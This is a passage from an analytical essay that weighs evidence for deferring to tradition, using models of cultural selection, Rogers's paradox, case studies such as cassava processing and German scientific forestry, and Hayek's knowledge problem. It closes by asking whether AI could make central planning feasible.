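The conclusion applies only to basic institutions such as constitutional government, where mistakes could be ruinous and nobody knows what would be best. It leaves ordinary laws and policies open to experiment. It also doesn't rank the tolerable options. Marquez doubts that anyone can tell whether New Zealand would be more prosperous in the long run under its present voting system or its previous one, so his argument gives neither an advantage.

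The less often harmful practices survive, the more strongly a practice's survival suggests that it is useful. Suppose a useful practice survives each generation with probability *u*, and a harmful one with probability *h*. By Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating a probability on new evidence, surviving *n* generations multiplies the odds that a practice is useful by (*u*/*h*)ⁿ.

In an invented example, a practice is equally likely to be useful or harmful at the start, and each generation 95% of useful practices survive, compared with 80% of harmful ones. After ten generations, about 60% of the useful practices and 11% of the harmful ones remain, so a practice that has lasted that long has about an 85% chance of being useful.

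Now suppose that powerful people benefit from the harmful practices, or that everyone follows them from habit, so that each harmful practice survives each generation with probability 0.94. After ten generations, or roughly 250 years, about 54% of the harmful practices remain, and the probability that a surviving practice is useful is only about 53%. Surviving that long is therefore almost no evidence that a practice is useful. Getting back to 85% would take about 160 generations, which is most of the time since the invention of writing.

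The starting odds also matter. If only one new practice in ten is useful, a practice that has lasted ten generations has a 38% chance of being useful, even with the more favourable survival rates. If harmful practices are more durable than useful ones, with a 0.97 chance of surviving each generation, age counts slightly against a practice, and a 50% chance of being useful falls to 45% after ten generations.

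These calculations assume that each generation is a separate test, which is true only if the generations faced different conditions. This is why Marquez insists on varied circumstances. Ten generations of good harvests do not test how a village shares food in a famine, and a custom that has passed many tests may still fail in conditions its followers have never met.

People also do not observe the societies that failed. If a custom has a 1% chance in each generation of destroying the society that follows it, about 90% of such societies will still exist after ten generations. People in all of them can truthfully say that the custom has never done them serious harm.

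Institutions also change while keeping their names. In *The Robustness or Resilience Argument in Practice* (2010), Marquez suggests discounting older evidence according to how much the institution has changed since. A steep discount leaves only a short, recent record, while a shallow one keeps a longer record that is more likely to include results nobody should have tolerated. For example, a defender of an old parliament can't fairly cite five centuries of experience while leaving out the centuries when only landowners could vote.

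The obvious objection to Marquez's second step is that people may have accepted an institution only because they had no choice. One reader of Kazuma's post replied, "Nothing is intolerable to the helpless." Slavery, the usual example of an oppressive institution that lasted, raises *h* in the formula. The argument therefore supports an institution more strongly if most people could have left or overthrown it.

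*Epistemic Arguments for Conservatism IV.5* also describes a case where the "not dead yet" criterion failed. On the remote Scottish island of St Kilda, people are believed to have dressed newborns' cut umbilical cords with a mixture of dung and oil from the fulmar, a seabird. The first recorded death from tetanus was in 1798 and the last in 1891, and in the mid-1800s it killed eight in ten children. By the time the islanders understood the cause and changed their practice, the population could not recover. Marquez concedes that, by his own argument, they should have kept the custom. They didn't know what was killing their children, and a community so close to extinction had good reason to fear new risks.

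### Useful practices that people cannot explain

Whether selection can build up knowledge that nobody understands is an empirical question. The best-known case is in *The Secret of Our Success* (2016), where the anthropologist Joseph Henrich describes how Tukanoan people in the Colombian Amazon prepare bitter cassava, a root that releases cyanide. Women scrape and grate the roots, wash the pulp to separate fibre, starch and liquid, boil the liquid into a drink, and leave the solids for about two more days before baking them. Boiling alone would remove the bitter taste and prevent immediate sickness, but enough cyanide could remain to cause serious illness years later. A woman who dropped the steps that seemed unnecessary would save hours of work and notice nothing wrong. Henrich also reports that Portuguese traders took cassava to Africa without the Amazonian methods, and that cyanide poisoning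 is still a problem there.

The history of cassava processing is more complicated than this story suggests. Tukanoans know that bitter cassava is poisonous and distinguish it from safe varieties, so they lacked only knowledge of its slow effects. Grating and washing also produce starch and flour, which people want anyway. African farmers developed their own methods, such as soaking, fermenting and drying the roots. In 1981, more than a thousand people in northern Mozambique developed a paralysing disease linked to cassava during a drought, when hungry families were eating roots that they hadn't dried for the usual time. The outbreak seems to have resulted more from hunger than from a missing tradition.

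The cassava example still supports a limited version of Henrich's claim, since people can follow a procedure that protects them from a danger they have never identified. It doesn't show that reasoning played no part in developing the procedure, and nobody recorded how it developed. *Shared intentionality, reason-giving and the evolution of human culture* raises the separate objection that someone who copies a technique without knowing why it works can't adapt it when the materials or surroundings change.

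Henrich and Henrich (2010), in *The evolution of cultural adaptations*, studied food taboos for pregnant and breastfeeding women in villages on Yasawa Island, Fiji. Some large reef fish and other sea animals there carry toxins that could harm a fetus or an infant. The taboos covered the most toxic species, and the researchers estimated that the taboos reduced a woman's chance of fish poisoning by 30% during pregnancy and 60% during breastfeeding. Women had learned the taboos from their families and from respected women in the community, which fits the idea that people copy selectively. Some of the taboos weren't useful, and the researchers tried to explain those too.

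It is harder to say how much the Fijians understood. In *Local and Traditional Ecological Knowledge of Fish Poisoning in Fiji*, a later study of several provinces, local people named the dangerous species, along with particular reefs and seasons. They said the poison in one kind of moray eel was in a black spot on the backbone. Some of these beliefs may be mistaken, but people who discuss poisonous fish in such detail could have worked out at least part of the taboo by noticing who fell ill. The case therefore doesn't cleanly separate selection from observation.

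*Food Taboos and Cultural Beliefs Influence Food Choice and Dietary Preferences* reports that pregnant women in South Africa's Eastern Cape avoided fish, potatoes and peaches, among other foods. No research has linked these foods to the harms the women feared. Some women still thought they had seen the taboos confirmed, because they blamed local children's ringworm and weak immunity on mothers who had eaten the forbidden foods. A visitor to Fiji or South Africa who heard only the rules could not tell which ones protected anybody.

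#### The wheel experiments

Nobody can rerun the history of cassava, but psychologists can set up small chains of learners and watch what they pass on. In an experiment that Maxime Derex and colleagues published in 2019, French students in 14 chains of five tried to make a wheel roll down a one-metre track as fast as possible. The wheel had four spokes, each with a weight that could slide in or out. Each student had five attempts, and the next student in the chain saw the last two arrangements and their speeds.

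The wheels' average speed on the last attempt rose from about 124 metres an hour in the first generation to about 146 in the fifth, out of a possible maximum of about 154. The students' understanding didn't improve, as measured by a ten-question test in which they predicted which of two wheels would be faster. The average score was 4.6 in the first generation and 4.5 in the fifth.

In another 14 chains, students could also pass on a written theory. This made little difference to speed, but it narrowed what the next student tried. Students who inherited a theory about one of the two relevant physical factors learned more about that factor and less about the other. So an explanation handed down with a practice can hinder learning, at least if the explanation is incomplete.

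A rival team in Lyon suspected that the test was flawed. *Technical reasoning is important to avoid reinventing the wheel*, a post by one of its members, points out that each question offered "no difference" as an answer, and that this answer was always wrong. Students who expected each answer to be right about equally often could have lost marks for a reason unrelated to physics. The Lyon team rebuilt the wheel, wrote longer tests without that option, and found that understanding did rise over the generations along with speed.

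Högberg, Lombard and colleagues ran a third version with 90 people in Gothenburg (*Human socio-technical evolution through the lens of an abstracted-wheel experiment*, 2024). They also scored the theories that participants wrote for their successors. These theories improved over the first four generations, and people with better theories tended to build faster wheels. Scores on the original kind of test were unrelated to the quality of the theories or the speed of the wheels. Högberg and colleagues concluded that the test was flawed, because participants had practice in building wheels but were tested on comparing pictures of them.

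The Lille result therefore can't support the claim that understanding stays flat while technology improves. The weaker claim that technology can improve faster than understanding, and without a full grasp of the cause, still stands. The research review *Trade-offs, control conditions, and alternative designs in the experimental study* holds that selective copying of successful solutions is enough for such improvement. But some understanding guides even the copying. Olivier Morin, a researcher on cultural evolution interviewed in Scientific American's *Humans Can Improve Technology without Really Understanding It*, noted that learners don't tinker at random and that the students had avoided plainly bad arrangements.

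In all three experiments, participants saw an exact speed or time within moments of each attempt, so they knew which arrangements were worth copying. This feature matters more for the defence of tradition, because people deciding whether to keep a marriage custom or a criminal penalty get no comparable feedback.

### Practices that last without working

Medicine offers many examples of bad practices that lasted because their results were hard to judge. Doctors bled patients for fevers, pneumonia and many other complaints from ancient Greece until well into the nineteenth century. Bleeding helps in a few conditions, such as iron overload, but for most of its uses it was useless or harmful. Intelligent doctors who wanted to save their patients still practised it for generations.

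Bloodletting lasted partly because most sick people recover whatever a doctor does, and each recovery seemed to count in its favour. If the patient died, the doctor could say that he had started too late or taken too little. In the 1830s the Paris physician Pierre Louis compared deaths among pneumonia patients who were bled at different stages. Of 41 patients bled in the first four days of illness, 18 died (44%). Of 36 first bled later, nine died (25%). The groups were small enough for the difference to be due to chance, and Louis had no comparison group of patients who were never bled. But early bleeding clearly did not show the dramatic benefit that doctors claimed for it, and comparisons of this kind gradually undermined a practice that had survived two thousand years of use.

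Tanaka, Kendal and Laland (2009) used a mathematical model to show that ineffective remedies can have an advantage over effective ones. In the model, people pick up remedies by seeing sick people use them. A useless remedy can be seen for longer, because the patient stays ill and keeps using it, whereas a good one cures the patient quickly and is then no longer used. Bloodletting might have persisted for this reason, or simply because nothing removed it.

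Suppose, again with invented numbers, that each day a patient takes a remedy there is a 5% chance that a neighbour adopts it. A remedy that cures the patient in four days gains an average of 0.2 new users per illness. A useless one that leaves the patient to recover in twelve days gains 0.6. A harmful one that prolongs the illness to sixteen days gains 0.8, if the patient survives and keeps taking it.

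The useless remedy has this advantage only if patients persist with it. If they gave it up after four days, it would gain only 0.2 new users, the same as the effective one. Neighbours must also copy what sick people do without comparing how soon they recover. Where both conditions hold, the remedies that spread will tend to be the worse ones, and long survival becomes evidence against a practice, as in the calculation where harmful practices survived at 0.97.

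The anthropologist Manvir Singh (2022) has a broader explanation, which he calls subjective selection. People keep the practices that seem to serve their goals. They can judge fairly accurately whether a bow shoots further, so bows get better. When the goal is rain, or a cure for an illness that comes and goes, people still compare specialists and techniques and keep the ones that impress them. Over time, rain ceremonies become more elaborate and convincing but still don't affect the weather.

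Singh's account can explain the mixed evidence. It also weakens the common inference that a sophisticated tradition must contain hard-won knowledge. A ritual with forty steps, a special language and years of training may contain such knowledge, as the cassava procedure does, but generations of people who wanted to be convinced could have produced the same complexity.

Political customs probably include some whose failures are easy to detect and some whose failures are not. Sailors who moor their boats badly will find out in the next storm, and so will their neighbours. A town that has always flogged thieves gets no such clear test of whether flogging works, because theft rises and falls for many reasons. The townspeople can credit flogging when theft falls and call for more of it when theft rises.

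## When inherited knowledge goes out of date

A tradition can work well for centuries and become a poor guide once conditions change. In much of Latin America, cooks traditionally boil dried maize with limestone or ash before mashing it into dough. Giuliano and Nunn explain in *Understanding Cultural Persistence and Change* (2021) that this helps the body absorb niacin and so prevents pellagra, a disease of people who eat little except maize. The method still works, but a family that can now afford a varied diet gets niacin from other foods and would lose little by skipping this step.

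Suppose the conditions that matter to a rule change with probability *u* in each generation. If people settled on the rule *t* generations ago and nobody has revised it since, the probability that those conditions still hold is (1 − *u*)ᵗ. For a rule that is 20 generations old, or roughly 500 years, that probability is about 82% if *u* is 1%, 36% if *u* is 5%, and 1% if *u* is 20%.

An outdated rule can still be right by luck. The anthropologist Alan Rogers used this formula in a model with two possible environments, each with one suitable behaviour (Rogers (1988), in *Does Biology Constrain Culture?*). The two environments are equally likely after a disturbance. In this model, the rule from 20 generations ago is right about 91% of the time when *u* is 1%, and 51% of the time when *u* is 20%. Luck would help less if there were more than two possible environments.

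Whether a rule is out of date depends on when people last checked it against results, which may be much more recent than when the rule began. A thousand-year-old planting date is still current if farmers compare it with the harvest every year, while an office dress code from 1990 may be out of date if nobody has checked it since.

The rate of change also differs by subject. Rogers suggests that the foods available to foragers may change too quickly for tradition to be a good guide to what to eat. Hunting techniques go out of date slowly and are hard to learn by trial and error, so a young hunter does better to copy.

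### Rogers's paradox

Rogers asked whether the ability to learn from others must benefit a species that evolves it. He imagined a species in which some members find out for themselves what works, which takes time and energy, while others copy a random member of the previous generation.

An online tutorial, *Model 18*, rebuilds the model with slightly different assumptions and convenient numbers. Everyone starts with one point and gains another by doing the right thing. People who try to work out the right thing on their own lose 0.2 points and succeed half the time, so they average 1.3. People who copy others lose no points for doing so. In each generation there is a 10% chance that conditions change and everything people did before becomes wrong.

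The first person to copy does well, averaging 1.45 points, because half of the previous generation was right and there is a 90% chance that conditions have stayed the same. As copying spreads, copiers increasingly copy other copiers, whose information is older. If everyone copied, nobody would discover what to do after a change, and the average would fall to 1.

Copying therefore spreads only until copiers do no better than searchers, which happens when about 83% of people copy. Searchers average 1.3 points whatever anyone else does, so copiers then average 1.3 too. The population is no better off than before anyone copied, a result that later researchers named Rogers's paradox. Only a third of people now do the right thing, compared with half when everyone searched, but the points they save by searching less exactly offset the points they lose by being wrong more often.

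This is close to the Burkean paradox, but in a changing world the stock of knowledge shrinks when people stop adding to it. Rogers calculated that if 90% of people copy others, their behaviour can stay well matched to the environment (a correlation of 0.9) only if the environment changes no more than about once in 162 generations, or nearly 4,700 years.

Rogers still thought human culture was plainly useful, and asked which feature missing from his model explains why. In the model, people don't prefer to copy the successful, don't improve what they copy, and don't consider how good their information is before deciding whether to copy. He also warned that the model suits farming and foraging better than social behaviour, where the best choice depends on what other people do.

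### Copying first and checking afterwards

*Critical social learning* (Enquist, Eriksson and Ghirlanda, 2007) added people who copy first, then search for themselves if the copied behaviour proves unsatisfactory. In the tutorial's simulation, these critical learners take over almost the whole population. The table compares three populations, using the same numbers as before.

| Population | People who search in an average generation | People doing the right thing | Average points |
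|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone searches | 100% | 50% | 1.30 |
| Rogers's mixture of copiers and searchers | 17% | 33% | 1.30 |
| Everyone copies, then searches if the copied behaviour fails | 18% | 91% | 1.87 |

Critical learners search hardly any more than Rogers's mixed population, but they search when the inherited behaviour has failed. Searchers in the mixed population also spend effort rediscovering what their parents already knew.

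This is probably the best defence of tradition against Rogers's result, and it supports a critical use of tradition much like Popper's. It assumes that people can tell when an inherited behaviour has failed. In the tutorial they always can, and checking doesn't reduce their payoff. If only one in ten of those who copy a wrong behaviour notices, the average falls to 1.33 points, barely more than if nobody had ever copied. If half notice, it is 1.74. A fisherman finds out in a day that his inherited fishing ground is empty, but the doctors who bled their patients could go a whole career without learning that the treatment was failing.

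Enquist and colleagues give further conditions under which critical learning can fail to compete with other ways of learning. People may copy very inaccurately, copying may take much more effort than searching, or the environment may change so often that inherited behaviour is rarely worth trying.

### Evidence from ancestral climates

Rogers's model predicts that people will rely less on tradition where conditions change more from one generation to the next. In Giuliano and Nunn's version, finding out for oneself how to act reduces a person's payoff, and acting correctly raises it. Nobody follows tradition once the chance of a disturbance per generation exceeds the reduction divided by the gain. If the reduction is a tenth of the gain, the threshold is 10%.

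Giuliano and Nunn tested the prediction with climate. They took temperatures that climate scientists had reconstructed from tree rings, ice cores and other natural records, averaged them over each of the seventy 20-year generations between 500 and 1900, and measured how much these averages varied in each part of the world. They then matched present-day people to the places where their ancestors had lived, mainly through ethnic group and language. They also used a World Values Survey question that asked people how closely they resembled someone who thinks it important to follow the customs handed down by religion or family, and scored the answers from 1 to 6.

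Across 74 countries, people whose ancestors lived in a more variable climate tended to value tradition less. An increase of one standard deviation in variability was associated with a score about 0.20 points lower, or 36% of a standard deviation in the country averages, after controlling for income, distance from the equator and other differences. Among people from different ethnic groups in the same country, the difference was only 0.076 points, or about 5% of a standard deviation in individual scores. A person's ancestral climate is therefore a very weak predictor of how much that person values tradition.

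They also found that the share of women in the labour force in 1970 strongly predicted the share in 2012 in countries with the most stable ancestral climates, but barely predicted it in those with the least stable. Children of immigrants from places with variable climates were less likely to marry within their group or to speak their parents' language at home.

Bertoli, Clerc and colleagues (2024) challenged part of this evidence in *Understanding cultural persistence and change*. They compared the article's descriptions of its methods with the computer code and reported 26 mistakes, 14 of which they could correct. After those corrections, by their count, nine of the 17 main estimates they re-examined became indistinguishable from zero. They did not re-test the comparison between countries.

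Giuliano and Nunn (2024), in *A Note on "Understanding Cultural Persistence and Change"*, replied that their tables were correct and that the proposed changes did not alter their conclusions. Much of the dispute is about people outside identified metropolitan areas. Bertoli and colleagues wanted to exclude them because the original article claimed to compare people living in the same place. Giuliano and Nunn conceded that some of their results on Indigenous American languages become much weaker without these people, but argued that excluding them discards most of the relevant sample. Both teams' tables support the finding that immigrant parents with variable ancestral climates are less likely to pass on their language. The broad pattern seems fairly credible, but the size of the effect on individuals is uncertain.

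Even if the pattern is real, the study measures how much people respect tradition, not whether their traditions are any good. It also suggests that people inherit some of their willingness to defer to tradition along with their customs. If so, that willingness partly reflects how fast the climate changed between 500 and 1900, which may be a poor guide to how much deference makes sense now.

### Technology and the loss of old conditions

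In an essay for the magazine Compact, Jon Askonas argues that conservatives failed to protect tradition because they ignored technology. His main example is fertiliser. For centuries, farmers kept their soil fertile by rotating crops and raising animals, and this work rewarded thrift, self-reliance and close attention to the land. After the Second World War, American explosives plants switched to making ammonium nitrate for farms. Fertiliser became cheap, harvests grew and crop prices fell, which bankrupted farmers who kept to the old methods. Those who remained had to know some chemistry and had less need for a large family to help.

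Askonas concludes that "a technological society can have no traditions". He thinks people can no longer simply conserve, and must decide what a good life requires and build technology that supports it. He adds that automation can remove the simple tasks on which beginners learn a craft. This is a separate danger, because a tradition could then die out while its knowledge was still useful.

The political scientist Kevin Munger makes a similar argument about media in *Why I am (Still) a Conservative (For Now)* (Munger, 2023). He argues that people gain experience at a roughly steady rate over a lifetime, while the flow of information has grown exponentially. Adults learned how to learn in a world that no longer exists, and the internet has made their children into very different people. On this view, older people's advice can go out of date within their lifetime.

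Munger draws nearly the opposite conclusion from Askonas. He wants to slow the technology down, starting with an American ban on TikTok, because he thinks public deliberation and a community's control over its own life require a stable media environment. In terms of the earlier calculation, he wants to reduce *u* so that inherited knowledge keeps its value, while Askonas takes a high *u* as given and wants people to rely more on their own judgement.

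Neither Munger nor Askonas estimates how fast the relevant conditions are changing. One reader of Munger's post pointed out that Alvin Toffler's *Future Shock* had made much the same argument fifty years earlier, so either people can cope with rapid change or the catastrophe has already happened. Askonas's conclusion is also too general. Cheap fertiliser changed what a farmer needed to know about soil, but it did not affect the reasons for an old warning against lending money to a brother who gambles. The argument works best when someone can name the condition that an old rule depended on and show that it no longer holds.

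### Hanson on cultural drift

In *Beware Cultural Drift* (2024) and related blog posts, the economist Robin Hanson argues that cultural selection needs many separate cultures, strong pressure on those that work badly, and norms that change slowly enough for the pressure to act on them. A few centuries ago the world had many peasant communities, and famine, disease and war often destroyed them. Today educated people in most countries share many of the same norms, and wealth and peace keep even badly organised societies alive. Norms also change faster, often because activists campaign to change them.

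Hanson thinks that under these conditions, widely shared norms may drift in harmful directions with little to correct them. He makes an exception for technology and business methods, because there are many firms and they often fail. His main evidence of harm is that birth rates have fallen below replacement level in most rich countries. If the trend continues, he thinks insular groups with many children, such as the Amish, could eventually displace the present culture.

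Hanson's use of birth rates has the same weakness as Hayek's use of population growth, because a norm that lowers the birth rate may still make people's lives better. Hanson may also overrate how well old norms were tested. If competition between groups is as slow as the New Guinea estimate suggests, many old norms faced little of it. Norms can also be tested in ways other than survival. Decades of medical research support the norm against smoking indoors, even though that norm took only a few decades to spread.

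His argument is stronger for norms whose effects take generations to appear and which nearly every country adopts at about the same time. Researchers studying such a norm have no long record of its effects and few societies without it for comparison.

Hanson's claim that new norms have had little testing can be true even if old norms have gone out of date. In an earlier example, a practice that had survived ten generations had an 85% chance of being useful, compared with 50% for an untested one. Suppose that a change in conditions would lower the old practice's chance to 50%, and that reformers who study present conditions can design a new practice with a 60% chance of being useful. The old practice is then the better bet if there is more than about a 29% chance that its conditions still hold. If conditions have a 5% chance of changing each generation, the old practice remains the better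 bet for 24 generations after it was last tested. If the chance is 20%, it remains so for five generations, and if the chance is 50%, for only one.

In this example, a new norm that people adopt because it is fashionable, without studying its effects, stays at 50% and never overtakes the old one. It could overtake the old one if changed conditions made old practices harmful more often than not. A norm from thirty years ago can go out of date just as an ancient one can.

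The old rule against sex before marriage made sense partly because couples had no reliable way to prevent pregnancy, and the contraceptive pill largely removed that reason within a generation. The newer norm of putting off children until both partners have established careers spread through much of the rich world in about two generations, so nobody has seen what happens to a society that follows it for two centuries. Neither norm has much support from its record, so people have to judge both on other evidence.

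## Knowledge a planner cannot collect, and whether AI can collect it

Reformers can sometimes improve on an outdated tradition, but first they have to find out what present conditions are. Even an honest, brilliant and well-staffed food minister would need to know which bakeries have spare flour today, how a baker tells by touch that dough is ready, whether people would buy a kind of bread that nobody has baked yet, and how ten thousand shops would react to one another if she changed a rule.

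These are four different obstacles. Facts about spare flour are dispersed but easy to state. The baker's touch is tacit knowledge, although a single baker may have all of it. Demand for the new bread can't be known until somebody bakes and sells it. Because the shops react to one another, the minister may be able to predict the general pattern but not the details.

Hayek developed much of this argument in a dispute about central planning. The economist Ludwig von Mises argued in 1920 that land and factories would have no market prices without private ownership, so planners could not allocate them efficiently. In the 1930s Oskar Lange and Abba Lerner answered that a planning board could set the prices itself, if it had enough information.

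### Dispersed knowledge

In *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, Hayek (1945) conceded that a panel of experts might have the best scientific knowledge. He was concerned with knowledge of "the particular circumstances of time and place". A shipper earns a living by knowing which steamers are about to sail half empty, and someone else knows of an idle machine or surplus stock that could fill a gap in supply. Such facts go out of date quickly. Hayek thought that if nothing ever changed, a planner could draw up one plan and keep to it.

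Facts of this kind reach a planning office as statistics, which officials produce by adding together things that differ in location and quality. Suppose a province needs 1,000 tonnes of wheat and has 1,000 tonnes in store, but half of it is damp and the other half is across a flooded river. The ministry's total is correct, but officials can't tell from it that bakers can't use any of the wheat.

Hayek concluded that planners must leave such decisions to the "man on the spot". That person also needs some information about the rest of the economy, which prices provide. If tin becomes scarce, its price rises. A canning firm then uses less tin or switches to another material, without knowing whether a mine has closed or someone has found a new use for tin. Demand for the other material grows, so its price rises too, and the adjustment spreads. Prices convey this information imperfectly because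 they leave out harms that nobody pays for, such as smoke from a smelter, and give more weight to the wants of people with more money.

Hayek thought that language and inherited rules, like prices, let people use knowledge that they don't individually have. But the argument is weaker for customs than for markets, because no price rises when a custom starts to do harm. The argument also supports local discretion more directly than it supports tradition. An ancient rule that every farm must sow on the same day stops farmers from using what they know about their own land, just as a new government order would. A new law that let each village choose its date would allow them to use that knowledge.

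### Tacit knowledge

The English philosopher Michael Oakeshott (1901–1990) based his criticism of political planning on a contrast between technical and practical knowledge. As his critic Falck explains in *Romanticism in Politics*, people can learn technical knowledge from a book, and much of it by heart. Practical knowledge exists only in use, and a learner acquires it by working alongside someone who has it. Oakeshott was willing to call it "traditional" knowledge. According to Partisan Review (1957), Oakeshott's "Rationalist" denies that practical knowledge is knowledge at all.

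Oakeshott held that a cookery book condenses what cooks know, so it is useful only to a reader who can already cook, according to an article published by FEE. He thought the same was true of politics. The philosopher Gilbert Ryle similarly argued at times, as VoegelinView notes, that knowing facts depends on knowing how to do things. A person who has memorised a rule must still know how to apply it, and a second rule about applying the first would raise the same difficulty.

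Scott's *Seeing Like a State* (1998) gives better evidence than the cookery example. Workers who want to put pressure on an employer sometimes "work to rule", which means following the official procedures exactly. This can bring production almost to a halt, because production depends on shortcuts and improvisations that are not in the rules, even though the managers who wrote the rules had every reason to make them complete.

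Oakeshott's conclusion goes further than this evidence supports. People learn to bake from books after some failed attempts, so they can gain practical knowledge by trying things themselves, without inheriting it from a master. Experience also teaches people whatever their position rewards, so a veteran politician may have learned mostly how to stay in office.

### Knowledge that comes from acting

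Even a planner who had every fact and skill that exists today would lack some knowledge. Boettke and Giguère, in *Markets and Machines*, argue that prices result from a process of discovery, so nobody can collect them beforehand as data. When lithium becomes scarce, buyers and sellers compete, and their competition produces a price that did not exist before. Entrepreneurs also try products that nobody has asked for, and lose money if they guess wrong. Hayek called competition a "discovery procedure" for this reason.

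A family may sincerely say in a survey how much they would pay for a flat near the station, then discover when they have to choose that they would rather keep the car. No survey could have collected that preference beforehand, because they had not yet formed it.

This rules out settling everything in advance, but governments can still experiment. A city can sell bus passes at different prices in three districts and see how many people buy them. It learns by acting, as an entrepreneur does. The remaining difference is that the entrepreneur bears the loss from a bad guess and so has a strong reason to stop, whereas the officials may not.

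### Patterns without details

In his Nobel lecture, *The Pretence of Knowledge* (1974), Hayek explained why more science would not remove the limit. A physicist can predict the pressure of a gas from averages, without following each molecule. But societies have what Hayek, borrowing a term from the scientist Warren Weaver, called organised complexity. The outcome depends on how the individual parts are connected, so averages are not enough to predict it.

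Hayek compared this to watching a ball game. To predict the result, an observer would need to know the state of each player's attention, heart, lungs and muscles at every moment. Someone who knows only the rules can still predict what kinds of moves the players will make. Hayek called this a pattern prediction and argued that it is still scientific because it can be proved false. Similarly, an economist can predict that a very low legal limit on bread prices will cause shortages without knowing which shop will run out first.

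Hayek said that the real difficulty was finding out the facts, and that modern computers could easily derive the predictions if somebody could supply those facts. He therefore advised reformers to work like gardeners, who provide good conditions for growth, rather than like craftsmen, who shape the result.

The lecture also shows how this argument can be misused. Hayek defended his own explanation of unemployment against a rival that had more quantitative support, while admitting that nobody could test his statistically. He may have been right, but the defender of any theory can say that nobody can measure the facts that matter most.

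### German scientific forestry

Scott's best-known case began in Prussia and Saxony between about 1765 and 1800. According to *Seeing Like a State*, rulers depended on their forests for revenue, and officials had noticed wood becoming scarce. Foresters used to divide a forest into one plot for each year the trees took to grow, and cut one plot a year. The plots held very different amounts of wood, so revenue was hard to predict.

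Johann Gottlieb Beckmann had his assistants count the trees in a sample plot. They walked through it side by side with boxes of nails in five colours, one for each size of tree, and marked every tree with a nail of the matching colour. The number of nails of each colour missing at the end gave the number of trees of each size. Mathematicians then calculated how much saleable wood a standard tree of each size contained and compared the results with real trees. With the resulting tables, a forester could estimate the yield of a whole forest.

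The tables measured commercial wood. They left out the leaves that villagers fed to their animals, the fruit they ate, the bark they used for medicine and tanning, and the grazing, hunting and charcoal-making in the forest. They also left out the dead wood, insects and fungi that helped keep the soil fertile.

The harm came when foresters began to remake the forests to fit the tables. They cleared the underbrush and planted trees of the same age in straight rows, often only Norway spruce. Villagers lost their grazing, food and medicines. But the new forests reversed the decline in the wood supply, earned more from the same land and were much easier to manage. A single crop could take eighty years to mature, so this success lasted a long time.

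The second crop grew less well than the first, which had apparently benefited from soil built up by the old forest. According to a passage that Scott quotes, the damage took about a century to show clearly, and output fell by 20 to 30% over two or three generations of pure spruce. Uniform stands were also more vulnerable to storms and pests. Foresters put up nest boxes for the birds that had lived in hollow trees, and raised ant colonies that schoolchildren looked after.

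Experts ignoring local knowledge explains only part of this case. Villagers knew how they used the forest, and officials could have asked them. The officials disregarded these uses mainly because the crown wanted revenue, which is a conflict of interest more than a lack of knowledge. The soil is a better example of ignorance, but the villagers probably couldn't have explained it either, since Scott says scientists still don't fully understand the processes. The old forest worked for reasons nobody had identified, which makes it more like Chesterton's fence than Hayek's half-empty steamers. A trial plot would have given encouraging results for most of a century before the problem appeared.

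The loss of 20 to 30% is relative to earlier spruce crops. Overcutting had already badly damaged many of the old forests, so even the poorer spruce crops may have produced more timber than the forests they replaced. The result was mixed by the planners' own measure, but plainly bad for the villagers.

### Objections to Scott

Scott wrote that the German model became standard throughout the world. Vandergeest and Peluso qualify this, at least on how forestry spread. They found that the United Nations' Food and Agriculture Organization did more to spread professional forestry than the colonial networks centred on Europe, although many colonial foresters later joined the organization.

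A more serious objection is that Scott chose schemes that failed, so his cases can't show how often planned schemes fail. One of his own examples, the standard modern beehive, is a success. Taking honey from an old straw hive often meant destroying the colony, whereas the modern hive lets the beekeeper remove some of the honey and leave the bees enough for winter. Governments have also succeeded, as when an international vaccination campaign led the World Health Organization to declare the world free of smallpox in 1980, though it relied on local people to report new cases. Scott accepts that simplified records make public health measures and poor relief possible.

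Local knowledge can also be wrong, as it was about the care of newborns on St Kilda. Scott denies that he admires local custom uncritically, and grants that practical knowledge often comes with domination and exclusion. This answers the charge that he overlooks injustice, but it doesn't help an outsider tell which local beliefs are true.

Scott also thinks a full-scale disaster requires simplified administration, an overconfident faith in rational design, an authoritarian state, and a society too weak to resist. *High modernism and expert knowledge* (2010) therefore interprets him as opposing authoritarianism rather than science. If so, his cases support the right to object at least as strongly as they support respect for inherited practice, since planners in a democracy may be just as ignorant, but people can tell them when they are wrong.

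### What AI changes

Since the 1930s, socialists have replied to Hayek and his allies that better computers would make planning feasible, as Conversable Economist's *Will AI Make a Planned Economy Feasible* (2023) recounts. Boettke and Giguère cite two recent versions of this argument. Jack Ma, a founder of the Chinese company Alibaba, has suggested that AI could fill the gaps in planners' information. The complexity scientist J. Doyne Farmer wants to combine data from every business on Earth to forecast crises and improve policy.

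*AI's Use of Knowledge in Society* (Brynjolfsson and Hitzig, 2025) makes the case with a formal model of a firm. (The slides for their presentation of the paper listed OpenAI among Hitzig's affiliations.) In a café chain, for example, if a local manager can't pass her knowledge of the neighbourhood on to headquarters, it is better in the model for her to own the café, because she then has more to gain from learning what customers like. If AI can record that knowledge and send it to headquarters, the gains from coordinating all the cafés may matter more than that incentive.

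Let *λ* be the factor by which coordination increases the value of a manager's extra effort, and *α* the fraction of that value, before the coordination gain, that she could still produce without headquarters. Suppose there are *N* similar cafés and headquarters can process information from only *K* of them. Central ownership is then sure to be better if

*λ* > (*N*/*K*) × (1 + *α*(*N* + 1)/(*N* − 1)).

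With 100 cafés and *α* at one half, *λ* must exceed about 6 if headquarters can process 25 cafés, but only about 1.5 if it can process all 100. AI therefore strengthens the case for central control both by making local knowledge transferable and by increasing *K*.

#### Collecting dispersed facts

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's examples show that a central office can collect a great deal of knowledge. In the 1980s, Mrs. Fields Cookies used a computer system to tell each shop when to mix dough, bake and hand out free samples. From 1987, Walmart linked its shops to headquarters by satellite, and central managers chose what each shop would stock. Both systems predate modern AI, which can process far more. But both companies bought their supplies at market prices and could lose customers to rivals, so their success is much stronger evidence that central control can work within a market than that it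 could replace one.

Goldfarb, in *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, similarly objects to drawing conclusions about socialism from the model. He adds that staff at a chain's headquarters also have tacit knowledge about marketing and supply chains. If AI can pass this on to a café owner, she may no longer need the chain. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig allow for this, but expect control to be centralised where decisions depend heavily on one another. So AI could favour central decisions about an electricity grid and local decisions about café menus.

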